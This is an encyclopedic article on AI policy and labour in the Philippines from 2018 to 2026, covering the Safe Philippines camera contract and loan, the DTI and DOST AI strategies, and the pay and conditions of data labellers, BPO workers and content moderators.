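# Artificial intelligence in the Philippines, 2018–2026: national strategies, data-labelling work, proposed laws and the ASEAN chairmanship

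## The Safe Philippines cameras and the first AI roadmap, 2018–2021

The Philippines, an island country of about 110 million people, buys most of its artificial intelligence (AI) from abroad and supplies much of the human labour behind it. Three government departments share responsibility for AI policy and compete for control of it. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) handles firms and investment, the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) funds research, and the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), created in 2016, runs the government's digital programmes. All three answer to the president, who was Rodrigo Duterte from 2016 to 2022 and has been Ferdinand Marcos Jr. since then.

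The Philippine Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. A bill has to pass three readings in each chamber, the two then agree on a single text, and the president signs or vetoes it. The president can also strike out single provisions of a budget and sign the rest. Each Congress lasts three years. Bills and resolutions still pending when it ends lapse, and members who still want them have to refile them in the next Congress, as two senators did in 2019.

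The DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021) noted that lawmakers of those years discussed AI mostly in terms of disruption such as job losses, especially in business process outsourcing (BPO). This industry does call-centre and back-office work for foreign companies and is one of the country's main sources of foreign income.

### The camera contract

The dispute over Safe Philippines, a police camera network with a reported facial-recognition function, began before the government had any AI strategy. The Department of the Interior and Local Government (DILG), which oversees the police, drew up a feasibility study for what was then called the "National Safe Cities Project" and sent it to the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), the state planning agency, in December 2016, according to PTV News' *Safe PH Project to improve police response time, deter crime*. *P.S. Res. No.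 187* (2019), by Ralph Recto, then the Senate's second-ranking officer and a former head of NEDA, gives the dates of the next steps. NEDA's board confirmed the project on 26 January 2018. On 19 July the Chinese embassy sent a shortlist of contractors that China's commerce ministry recommended: a consortium of Huawei and China Electronics Technology Group; China Machinery Engineering Corporation; and China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC), a state-owned firm. The DILG issued a notice of award to CITCC on 16 November and signed the supply contract on 19 November. The next day, Duterte and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, watched the two sides exchange the signed papers in Manila.

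The DILG called this a bidding, but the bid documents admitted only the three firms on China's list, according to a summary by BRI Monitor, a project that grades the openness of Chinese-funded infrastructure deals. Accounts of how two of them dropped out differ. Eduardo Año, the interior secretary, said that Huawei and China Machinery had failed to meet the bid committee's specifications. Officials at a Senate budget hearing that December said that China Machinery did not qualify and that the Huawei consortium had not submitted its documents, according to The Philippine Star's *DILG, Chinese firm to install P20-billion CCTV network*. Either way, CITCC had no rival left. Huawei then returned to the project as CITCC's main equipment supplier, so Año's assurance that Huawei had lost the bid was accurate but did little to answer his critics.

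The order was for 12,000 cameras. According to BRI Monitor's summary of the bid documents, 10,000 were for Metro Manila, some of them inside jails, and 2,000 were for Davao City, Duterte's home town, with up to 3,500 outdoor sites across the two areas. Phase one covered 18 local governments. *Safe Philippines Project* (2019), by the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development (DEPDev, called NEDA until 2025), lists them as the capital region's 16 cities and one municipality, plus Davao City. Each local government would get its own command centre, and a national centre would oversee them, with a back-up data centre at Clark, north of the capital.

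Facial recognition makes this an AI project, but reports differ on which part of the system has it. The Philippine Star put facial and vehicle recognition software in the command centre, while BRI Monitor put it in the cameras. Mandhana (2019), in *Huawei project hits snag in Philippines*, wrote that the police would use it to identify suspects. In his published defence of the project in December 2018, Año discussed evidence-gathering and the arrest of suspects but did not mention facial recognition. DICT officials told the Senate hearing that nobody had consulted them.

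### What it cost

The different sums reported for Safe Philippines are consistent with one another. The "P20 billion" in headlines is the approved project cost, P20,313,920,000. BRI Monitor gives the estimate in the bid documents as $398 million, which is the same amount at about P51 to the dollar. CITCC's contract price was slightly lower, at $396,808,479.

The deal was a supply contract, although press reports and senators in 2018 often called it a P20 billion loan. The borrowing came two and a half years later. The fullest record of it is AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1*, an entry in a database of Chinese development finance. On 23 July 2019 the Philippine government applied to the Export-Import Bank of China for $337,287,207.15, exactly 85% of the contract price. The government would have had to pay the other 15%, about $59.5 million.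 (Mandhana, writing five months before the application, put the Philippine share at 20%, or nearly $80 million.) The loan signed on 17 June 2021 was smaller, $275,942,177, because only 16 of the 18 local governments had joined by then, without Davao City and Makati, the capital's business district. The Philippines could ask for another $61,345,030.15 if those two joined, which would have brought the total back to the sum in the application. The $257.9 million in AidData's title mistakenly swaps two digits of the loan amount.

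The loan carried 2% interest over 20 years, with no principal repayments for the first seven, plus a management fee and a commitment fee of 0.3% each.

### The senators' objections

The most widespread objection was the risk of espionage. Recto filed Senate Resolution 990 in January 2019 to ask for an inquiry into the security risks, and the version he refiled that November set out his reasons. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work and to keep it secret. Huawei had been accused of enabling a back door that sent data from the African Union's headquarters to Shanghai for five years, and Poland had arrested a former Huawei sales director on spying charges. The United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand had barred or restricted its equipment. Recto also told Mandhana that the dispute between China and the Philippines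 over the South China Sea heightened these fears, and asked whether the Philippines could not build such a system without China.

These concerns were about Huawei's alleged conduct elsewhere or what Chinese law would permit, not about a flaw in the design of the Philippine system. The government's national security adviser had certified that the contractor raised no security issue, and a Huawei spokesman told Mandhana that the concerns had "no basis in fact". But Recto was asking for an inquiry, and a legal duty to cooperate with Chinese intelligence seems enough reason to hold one.

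Leila de Lima, an opposition senator and former justice secretary, raised privacy concerns as well as security ones. In Resolution 978, she asked the Senate to find out what information the cameras would collect about people in streets, squares and residential areas, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *De Lima seeks Senate probe on P20-B CCTV network project* (2018). She tied the question closely to the Chinese equipment. BRI Monitor's researchers raised a related concern that applies whatever the supplier's nationality. Hackers had broken into Philippine government systems several times in recent years, so a large store of street video might not be safe even if only Filipinos controlled it.

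Recto's other two complaints were about procedure. The loan was tied, meaning the borrower has to spend the money on the lender's own firms, and he thought officials had hurried it through. In the Senate of the Philippines' *Senate budget provision blocks payment for Chinese CCTV project* (2019), he said NEDA could produce almost no papers for a project of a size that usually generates volumes of them. The executive had put P7.42 billion for it into the 2019 budget proposal by July 2018, four months before there was a contract. Recto said he did not oppose an emergency response system as such, "because the Filipino people need it".

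These procedural complaints are the best supported, since the shortlist and the dates come from official records. "Hurried" describes the end of the process better than the earlier stages. NEDA had the feasibility study for 13 months before it approved the project, but the DILG picked a contractor just 57 days after sending its approved budget to the finance department.

Año answered most of this in December 2018. He described the system as an upgrade of the 911 emergency line and said it was not primarily for surveillance. He said it would cut crime by 15% and improve police response times by 25%. The contractor's figure for response times was 24% and the mayor of Marikina's was 20%, but nobody published how any of these figures were calculated. Año also said the DILG would install and pay for its own firewalls, and that the system would hold no classified data. A year later he promised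 that no Chinese advisers or technicians would take part once the equipment was in place.

The Senate was slow to take up the inquiry. It referred Recto's resolution to its defence committee and, secondarily, to its foreign relations committee. Rappler noted in January 2019 that the chamber had not investigated any Chinese deal since Duterte took office in 2016. Both resolutions lapsed with the 17th Congress in mid-2019. Recto refiled his in November as Resolution 187, and De Lima followed in December with *P.S. Res. No. 275* (2019).

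### The budget block and the veto

The senators could act faster through the 2019 budget. It listed P7.42 billion for Safe Philippines under "unprogrammed appropriations", a reserve that the executive may spend only if extra revenue or foreign loans come in. The amount is about $145 million at P51 to the dollar, well above either estimate of the Philippine share, so the item presumably covered some of the loan money too.

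The Senate passed its version of the budget on 21 January 2019 with two provisions aimed at the project, as Aguinaldo (2019) reported. One barred the use of unprogrammed funds for any public video surveillance system whose suppliers "are considered as serious risks to national security or interest" or had figured in cases of hacking or cyber espionage anywhere in the world. The Senate's press office said the text "distinctly names one project only", but the wording names none and does not specify who decides which suppliers are a risk. The other listed the foreign-assisted projects that could draw on the budget and omitted Safe Philippines. Congress kept the block in the budget it passed in early February. Officials told Mandhana that only a presidential veto could now save the deal.

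Duterte signed the budget on 15 April 2019, and Tadalan's *Duterte vetoes P95-billion items as he signs 2019 budget into law* notes that it became Republic Act 11260. He vetoed the first provision, Special Provision No. 17, so the Senate's ban on paying for the cameras never took effect. The whole provision is struck out in the copy on the budget department's website, according to BusinessMirror's *Duterte vetoes budget restriction on funding* (2019). Duterte said the ban cut into the president's constitutional power to borrow abroad, which he claimed as "chief architect of foreign policy". He let the list of projects stand under "conditional implementation", but added that it must not limit him in negotiating other foreign loans. De Lima copied both the provision and the reason for the veto into her December resolution.

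### How the project ended

The DILG still had no loan after the block was gone. In July 2019 NEDA officials told it to produce a radio-frequency permit, signed agreements with the participating local governments, and a plan for linking the cameras to those of the transport system. Marikina became the pilot city in October, according to The Philippine Star's *Marikina chosen as pilot area for 'Safe Philippines Project'* (2019), and was allotted 234 cameras. The DILG formally launched the project there on 22 November, as the Philippine News Agency reported. In March 2020 a cabinet committee told the DILG to go ahead with whichever local governments had signed, and in August NEDA certified that the department had met the conditions. The loan was signed ten months later.

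By then Duterte had a year left in office. In May 2022 Epimaco Densing, a DILG undersecretary, announced that the department had dropped the project because the funding had come too late to carry it out under Duterte. He said the decision was now up to the Marcos administration, but added that "we highly recommend the project" (Tupas, 2022, *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*).

AidData's researchers could not tell whether the loan was still in effect, and left the project coded as in implementation. DEPDev's *Annex 3 B Financial Performance of Ongoing NG Project Loans* (2023) lists the Safe Philippines loan as "Cancelled". The loan took effect on 6 August 2021 and closed on 21 July 2022, three weeks into Marcos's term. Its net commitment, which the planning agency defines as the loan amount minus all cancellations, is zero. A borrower cannot cancel money it has already drawn,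 so the Philippines drew none of the loan. By comparison, the same table still shows $0.1 million for a World Bank loan for a Manila bus line that was also cancelled in 2022. The table covers only principal, so it does not show whether the Philippines ever paid the management fee of $827,826.53.

It is very unlikely that any of the 12,000 cameras were installed under the contract. The loan was to cover most of the cost, and Tupas consistently described the cameras as things the project "would have" installed. The Marikina launch seems to have been only a ceremony. No other Chinese loan replaced the first in the next year and a half. DEPDev's *Annex 3 B List of Active Project Loans in 2023 with Financials* (2024) lists eight loans from China, for bridges, a dam, irrigation and a railway, but none for cameras, and the last status on record is cancellation.

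In a document that reporters obtained in July 2022, NEDA blamed the delay on late funding from Beijing, according to Radio Free Asia's *Duterte aide*, but that explains only part of it. Of the nearly 31 months between the contract and the loan, the Philippine side took eight to apply and another thirteen to meet its own agencies' conditions. The Senate's resistance may have added to the delay, but no official gave it as the reason.

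### The DTI's roadmap of May 2021

On 5 May 2021, six weeks before the camera loan was signed, the DTI launched the country's first AI strategy. Trade secretary Ramon Lopez said the strategy put the Philippines among the first 50 countries to have one, and that AI could raise national output by 12%, or $92 billion, by 2030 (Crismundo, 2021, *DTI eyes PH as AI powerhouse in region*). The 12% estimate came from the consultancy Kearney, and in the roadmap the DTI made it conditional on "favorable actions".

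The DTI gave the roadmap five aims:

- to keep local industries competitive in the region and the world;
- to pick out the areas where government, industry and society should put their time and money;
- to get government, industry and universities working together on research;
- to prepare workers for future jobs;
- to draw the biggest international companies into the country.

It then set 42 tasks, each with the agencies responsible for it.

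| Area | Tasks | Main lines of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digitisation and infrastructure | 1–12 | Cheaper and faster internet, open government data, a national data centre, shared computing power for researchers |
| Research and development | 13–27 | Research grants, joint projects between universities and firms, support for start-ups, a national research centre |
| Workforce | 28–39 | Data science in secondary schools, teacher training, more graduate students, retraining of employees |
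| Regulation | 40–42 | Open competition, easier business rules, an ethics committee |

One of the DTI's targets was to raise the country from 50th of 131 in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking, to the top 30, and to the top three in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), within five years. The department also wanted at least five well-known technology, farming or manufacturing companies to set up in the country by 2023. Despite the Senate's doubts about Huawei, the DTI listed it with Apple, Samsung and Microsoft as examples of the technology companies it hoped to attract.

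Most of the plan depended on a National Center for AI Research. It would employ full-time scientists and engineers, house the data centre and the researchers' computing cloud, and help micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), which make up 99% of Philippine firms, use AI on their own data. The DTI proposed to start with hackathons and small projects under a government-funded programme, then build up to the centre. At the launch, Lopez presented the centre as led by the private sector, according to the Manila Bulletin's *PH to establish AI research center* (2021). The centre did not open until July 2024, when the DTI launched it with a second version of the roadmap (DTI, 2024).

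Funding was the obvious weakness. The country spent about $0.8 billion a year on all research, less than 0.2% of its economic output. The DTI suggested that the government consider adding another $0.8 billion, which would have raised the share to 0.4%. The international benchmark was 1%, and Philippine experts recommended 2%. The roadmap had no budget of its own, and the council of departments, companies and universities that was to steer it was still only a proposal.

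Three of the 42 tasks concerned regulation, and two of those were about making business easier. The third was to form a committee of ethicists, human rights lawyers, academics and industry experts to guard against misuse of data and algorithms. The DTI recommended that the committee look to the European Union's requirements on human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. The DTI also wanted to explore a "regulatory sandbox", where firms can try out new products under supervision, but it proposed no AI law or regulator. For privacy it relied on the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which it wrongly described as modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. It listed "Peace, Order, and National Security" among possible government uses of AI but set out no rules for police cameras or facial recognition, although Safe Philippines was still active.

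The DTI was blunter about jobs. It quoted a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over 48% of what Philippine employees do, equivalent to 18.2 million jobs, including 6 million in farming and related work, 3.4 million in retail and 2.4 million in manufacturing. The estimate measures what is technically possible and does not forecast layoffs. The DTI contrasted this with 10 million new jobs in data science and big data between 2018 and 2023, but did not say where they would be. That figure can hardly refer to the Philippines alone, where the whole services sector employed about 23 million people. The DTI gave no estimate of job losses in BPO, and hoped that the country would turn from an outsourcing hub into a hub for data processing and analytics.

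The DTI also expected more Filipinos to work through online platforms, where they already made up a disproportionate share of freelancers. It warned that such work could lead to discrimination, overwork and weaker bargaining power, but elsewhere in the roadmap it asked for a more flexible labour market with "elasticity of working hours". None of the roadmap's 42 tasks dealt with pay or contracts on the platforms. The closest the DTI came was to suggest, as a research project, a jobs site that would show workers the going wage and fair contract terms.

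## Data labellers, call-centre workers and content moderators, 2022–2026

When the DTI launched its roadmap in 2021, many Filipinos were already labelling data for American AI companies through online platforms. Data labelling means marking up images, video or text, or rating a model's answers, so that developers can train AI systems on the results. Some labellers freelance through these platforms, and others are employees of BPO firms. Pay is low in both groups, but in practice only the employees have a legal minimum wage.

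### How a labelling platform pays

The best-documented platform in the Philippines is Remotasks. It belongs to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that has worked for Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the US Department of Defense. Washington Post reporters visited Remotasks workers in Cagayan de Oro, a coastal city on the southern island of Mindanao, for *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023).

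A client sends Scale raw data, such as video for a self-driving car, and Scale splits it into small tasks, such as telling pedestrians from palm trees. Freelancers, known as taskers, train for a project, take on tasks and expect a set amount for each. Finished work goes through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluate it. If they approve it, Remotasks credits the tasker through a service such as PayPal. If they reject it, the tasker may have to redo it, or may get as little as 2% of the original payment, or nothing. The platform's terms also let it withhold pay, remove people from projects and close their accounts over work it considers inaccurate. Jonas Valente, a researcher at Oxford University, told the reporters that this pushes much of the cost of quality control onto the taskers.

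Charisse, a 23-year-old tasker, said she spent four hours on a task that should have earned her $2, and that Remotasks paid her 30 cents, or 7.5 cents an hour. The minimum wage at the time was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region, or 75 cents to $1.25 an hour over an eight-hour day, so she made at most a tenth of the legal rate. Even the full $2 would have been below the minimum, at 50 cents an hour. Jackie, 26, expected $50 for three days' work, which is well above any regional minimum, but received $12, or $4 a day.

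### The Remotasks investigation

The reporters interviewed 36 current and former taskers, and 34 of them said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. The true share among all taskers was probably lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist. But the Post also had evidence that did not depend on who agreed to an interview. It had payment records and access to an internal messaging platform, where supervisors regularly posted notices of late or missing payments, on some projects several times in a month.

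Taskers said they could earn as much as $200 a week at first. Rates plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. On some projects, pay for a task fell from $10 to less than one cent, according to a former employee of Smart Ecosystem Philippines Inc. (SEPI), the company Scale set up to run Remotasks in the country. SEPI had at least seven sites in Cagayan de Oro, including a five-storey building where some 900 taskers worked in shifts.

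The number of people doing this work is uncertain. Former employees estimated that 10,000 or more Filipinos worked on Remotasks, which is plausible if one building held 900. Remotasks advertised more than 240,000 taskers worldwide, but Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, would not confirm a figure. The Post's other number, more than two million Filipino "crowdworkers" across all platforms, came from informal government estimates and is much less reliable. It would mean that more Filipinos did crowdwork than worked in the country's contact centres. The DICT admitted that it did not know what people on these platforms earned, so the government probably did not have a good count of them either.

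Scale replied that "delays or interruptions to payments are exceedingly rare", which is hard to reconcile with its own supervisors' messages. It said it was continually improving the pay system, that trained specialists reviewed disputes, and that it had always designed the work to be flexible. But one worker said Remotasks locked him out the day after he confronted his supervisor about unpaid tasks, and another said he lost more than $150 when the platform removed him.

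Philippine officials told the Post they were alarmed but unsure how to regulate the platform. They also worried about stifling a new industry. Ivan John Uy, then head of the DICT, called data annotation an "informal sector" and said that "regulatory protective mechanisms are not there". The Post reported no inquiry or penalty. The Department of Labor and Employment, not the DICT, is responsible for enforcing wages.

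The main legal obstacle is that taskers are contractors. Only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, paid leave and protection against dismissal. Cheryll Soriano, who studies digital labour at De La Salle University in Manila, explained to the reporters that platforms replace these rules with their own terms and conditions by signing people up as freelancers. A tasker who wanted the minimum wage would first have to prove that he or she was an employee. This might be easier for people who worked shifts in SEPI's offices than for those who worked at home, but few would bring a case over $12 or $150, especially if they could lose their account for complaining.

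### Platform work after 2023

It is unclear whether Remotasks still has taskers in the Philippines. In March 2024 it shut thousands of accounts in African countries, according to *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024). Scale also runs Outlier, where people write prompts for language models and rate the answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser offered "verified Outlier accounts" from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. If the offer was genuine, Outlier had at least accepted sign-ups from the Philippines.

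The complaints about Outlier resemble the earlier ones about Remotasks. Workers in five countries, none of them the Philippines, said the platform mostly did not pay for training and meetings, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One worker in Portugal earned roughly the minimum wage, or less if those hours are counted. In July 2026 a petition titled *stop outlier ai scale ai from withholding earned wages from contractors* reached 1,000 signatures. The petitioner, who did not state their country, said Outlier had closed their account overnight and kept $170.

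Fairwork, an Oxford University project that scores companies on labour standards, gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 in 2023. Its later survey of more than 750 online workers in 100 countries is a better guide to how common non-payment is across the industry. In that survey, 31% said a client or platform had failed to pay them at some point, and 38% reported late payment. These rates are high, but far below the Post's 34 out of 36. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports that only 4 of the 16 platforms Fairwork rated could show that workers consistently earned the local minimum wage after costs.

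Little of the money in AI reaches the labellers. By October 2025, Meta had invested $14 billion in Scale and hired Wang to lead its own AI work. Antonio Casilli, a French sociologist who interviewed click workers from 30 countries, found that most were between 18 and 30 and earned low wages (AFP, 2025). He expected demand for human-checked data to last as long as AI systems learn from data.

### Labelling as an employee: Appen in Cavite

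Appen, a labelling company founded in Australia, uses freelancers around the world but also employs people on site in Imus, Cavite, just south of Manila. About 1,400 data workers were there in September 2024, when Fairwork (2025) began the most detailed study of such a workplace in the Philippines. Researchers visited the site, read its contracts and policies, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14. Outside reviewers scored the evidence separately before everyone agreed on a result. Appen consented to the study and emailed the invitation to its staff. Participation was voluntary, so the survey percentages describe those who answered and not the whole workforce.

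Fairwork gave Appen 4 points out of 10: one for paying the minimum wage, two for fair management and one for giving workers a collective voice. Appen got none for working conditions or contracts. Fairwork awards a point only where it has enough proof, so a missing point does not necessarily mean that a company broke the standard.

The basic wage was about P644 a day ($11.04), 15% above the regional minimum of P560. Over an eight-hour day that is $1.38 an hour, about 18 times what Charisse made on her task. It may still not have been enough to live on. Only 5% of those surveyed never worried about covering their living costs, while 57% worried most of the time or always. Appen argued that the living-wage estimate by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, should apply to a family's combined income. But IBON told Fairwork to apply it to each earner, because nobody can know how many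 earners a family has.

The greater weakness was job security. As employees, Appen's workers were entitled to a minimum wage for the days they worked, but they were not guaranteed any work. Appen hired them for the length of a client's project, with no end date in the contract. When a project ended or slowed down, the company put workers on "mandatory time off", without pay or benefits, until it needed them for another project. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one worker who had been at the company on and off for nearly six years said it had sometimes lasted months. Nearly half of those surveyed had been there for three years or more, and none of these long-serving workers had the option of a permanent contract.

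Some projects also measured "tool time", the hours a worker spent submitting tasks, and counted anyone who paused for two minutes as idle. One annotator said she and her colleagues clicked each other's mice so they could go to the toilet. Workers in their first year had no paid leave, and some worked on their rest days to make up for sick days.

Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It stopped using Time Doctor, a program that could monitor workers' screens, and removed trade union membership from the data it said it might collect. It also improved the appeals process for dismissals and quality scores, and set up a monthly forum where workers can raise complaints during paid time. Several other changes concerned content moderators. None of the changes raised wages or ended mandatory time off. Managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for new workers as near-term goals.

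### Jobs and revenue in outsourcing

Labelling is a small part of the outsourcing industry, which had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. Contact centres and related services accounted for 1.68 million of the jobs, about 60,000 more than a year earlier. But in July 2026 the industry's main lobby, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), cut the 2028 targets it had set in 2022. The table combines figures from *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* (Zapanta) and *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026). The last column is revenue divided by jobs.

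| Year | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, recorded | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2027, forecast | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million | $22,800 |
| 2028, low case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |

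IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, presented the new plan as a move "from capacity to capability", with growth coming from the value each worker creates (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). The plan's figures only partly support this. Revenue per worker rises from its 2025 level, but only to the level implied by the 2022 plan. The main difference between the two plans is that the new one projects a smaller industry.

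AI was only one reason for the cut. Madrid also blamed clients' slower investment decisions and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Poland and Colombia. For the low case, he cited policy problems, the supply of skilled workers, infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business in the Philippines. The industry would probably have missed the old target even without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan calculated that reaching 2.5 million jobs from the 2025 level would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, when the actual rate in 2025 was 3.7%.

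In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) described the pattern as growth without jobs. The figures so far show that employment is still growing, but more slowly. In IBPAP's low case, however, the industry would employ 50,000 fewer people in 2028 than in 2025.

Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect are far larger than any recorded loss. In February 2026 the International Labour Organization estimated that 12.7 million Filipino jobs, more than a quarter of the total, were exposed to generative AI. A year earlier, researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that BPO had the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement of any Philippine industry, according to *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026).

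Researchers generally make such estimates by rating how much of each occupation's work AI could do, then counting the people in occupations with high ratings. To estimate the risk of displacement, they also have to judge whether AI would help workers or take over their work. Like the McKinsey estimate in the DTI's roadmap, the results are not forecasts of layoffs. Most of the 12.7 million work outside outsourcing, since BPO would account for only 15% of them even if every BPO job were exposed.

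### Retraining or displacement

Employers argue that AI changes existing work and creates new kinds of work. The contact centres' association said that new services and job categories were already emerging (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). Madrid said in July that AI had affected some entry-level jobs, but that companies had been able to redeploy those workers. Punongbayan saw openings in complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated systems.

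He also cited a 2025 finding that AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. With a 15% gain, firms could do the same amount of work with 13% fewer people, or about 220,000 fewer in Philippine contact centres. Firms would need 15% more work from clients to keep everyone employed. Clients might send more if AI makes the service cheaper, but Punongbayan warned that demand might rise only slightly.

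He also pointed out that a rising total does not rule out displacement, because firms can cut some posts while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without AI. Stanford researchers found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was lagging behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring, though they did not claim that AI was the cause. If something similar happened in the Philippines, it would show up first as fewer job offers to new entrants, which a count of layoffs would miss.

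Workers' groups say that displacement has begun. John Kyle Enero of the BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN) told Guanzon that the group had documented AI projects that led to "floating status", in which a company keeps people on its books without work or pay, much like Appen's mandatory time off. Employment totals can therefore overstate how many people have work if companies count floating staff. BIEN lobbied in October 2026 for a bill against floating status. Enero also said that BPO workers already retrain constantly, and that this usually leads to higher targets with no rise in pay.

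The largest specific case in late 2026 was at TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm, where client account closures and a restructuring reportedly affected more than 1,000 regular employees (Ayeng, 2026, *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns*). BPO Employees Solidarity (BES), a workers' group, tied the case to AI and alleged forced redeployment, demotions and wage cuts. It threatened a national work stoppage and complained that DEFA, the new ASEAN digital trade agreement, had no enforceable protection for workers. BES was still small and expected just over 100 people at its first general assembly, so it probably could not stop work across the industry.

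Both sides agree that companies are moving people out of jobs affected by AI, but they disagree about what those people move into. IBPAP has not published how many workers its members redeployed, or at what pay, so Madrid's assurance carries little weight. Punongbayan proposed judging publicly funded training by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. Dominic Ligot, the AI ethicist who called the Remotasks workplaces "digital sweatshops" in 2023, told Ayeng that AI's threat to the industry was "significant but manageable".

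### Content moderators

Content moderators review posts and images and remove those that break a platform's rules. Technology companies mostly contract this work out, so the employer is usually a BPO firm. At Appen's Imus site, moderators work in the same building as people who label photos of bags and shoes. Fairwork reported a single fixed wage for the site, P16,223 a month ($278) including allowances, and mentioned no extra pay for handling disturbing material.

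One moderator told Fairwork that graphic content had become normal to them, and that the harm showed up in their dreams, conversations and household chores. Another said they pictured such content when off duty, but that the company provided support and "you get used to it as time goes by". Fairwork did not measure how many moderators became ill, so these accounts do not show how widespread the harm is.

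Most of Appen's protections date from the assessment. From November 2024 it gave moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, access to counselling and temporary transfers to other work, and in 2025 it added psychological assessments and three check-ins a year. Counselling continues for two weeks after a moderator leaves. UNI Global, an international union federation, recommends at least 24 months, which seems more sensible because psychological harm may take time to appear. Although moderators can ask to change projects, many felt they had little choice but to accept what was available, because under their contracts a worker who leaves one project may face unpaid time off before the next.

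AI has so far changed this work more clearly than it has replaced it. Appen's software can blur images to protect moderators, but managers acknowledged that moderators have to unblur an image when they cannot judge it otherwise. Some of the labelling in Imus is used to build automated moderation systems that could take over part of the job. Moderation also now covers AI models' answers as well as users' posts, and workers on platforms such as Outlier check those answers for violent or otherwise inappropriate material.

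Fairwork concluded in 2025 that most content moderation still relied on people. No one has published a count of Filipino moderators who have lost work to AI. In the TaskUs case, BES did not say how many of the 1,000 employees were moderators, or how many of the accounts closed because of AI.

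## Newer AI strategies, election deepfake rules and the AI law in Congress, 2022–2026

Since 2025 the Philippines has had two national AI strategies from different departments. The DTI launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) in July 2024 as an update of its 2021 roadmap. The DOST wrote the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH), which President Marcos approved in May 2025. Each department also opened its own national research centre. Both strategies are plans for government action without the force of law, so private companies have no duty to follow them.

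### The DTI's roadmap of 2024

The DTI drew up NAISR 2.0 with support from the Asian Development Bank. The new version covered generative AI, ethics and governance. It also named four obstacles: few local uses for AI, too few people and too little equipment in industry, firms' difficulty planning what to do with their data, and uncertainty about regulation. Its seven "strategic imperatives" cover connectivity, data, education, retraining, ethics, research and the use of AI in business. Most of these were already in the 2021 plan.

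The DTI acted under the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act, an industrial policy law that gave it a reason to plan for AI but no power to regulate it. The roadmap's main spending target was to raise the country's research spending of all kinds from 0.30% to 1% of economic output. A trade department cannot decide to more than triple that spending.

The clearest result is the Center for AI Research (CAIR), which opened on the same day. Its first head, Erika Fille Legara, started with a small team of data scientists. The team was considering using Amazon's AI services in healthcare and later in agriculture. The DTI was also discussing joint research with Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore. This was a modest start compared with the centre planned in 2021.

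### The DOST's strategy of 2025

Science secretary Renato Solidum presented NAIS-PH as a proposal on 30 April 2025. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy* reports that Marcos approved it at a cabinet-level meeting on 20 May, and the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM* confirms this. In June, however, palace press officer Claire Castro said the DOST was still working on a framework (Daily Tribune, 2025). Marcos had probably approved an outline, with details to follow.

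The strategy has five parts: infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and policy, and deployment. The DOST scheduled them in phases from 2024 to 2028, and the first year had ended by the time Marcos approved the plan. The plan's most measurable target is a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing power by 2028, with a national computing centre and new regional sites. The DOST also wanted its regional offices to match small firms with suitable AI tools.

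Solidum later said the department was looking to invest more than P9.9 billion (about $170 million at P58 to the dollar) in AI projects, according to the DOST. The department still has to get its funding from Congress each year.

In February 2026 the DOST opened the National AI Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI) to carry out the strategy. According to *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation*, by the department's technology institute, DOST-ASTI, the centre coordinates research priorities and standards across government, universities and industry. It also provides shared computing, storage and networks, and runs AI platforms that other agencies can adapt for health, disaster response, farming or traffic.

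Much of this existed before NAICRI. The institute has offered researchers free supercomputing since 2014, and an AI weather forecasting system developed with Atmo, an American company, went into use in 2024. Its forecasts have a resolution of two kilometres and reach 14 days ahead. NAICRI's task is mainly to connect such projects and keep them going.

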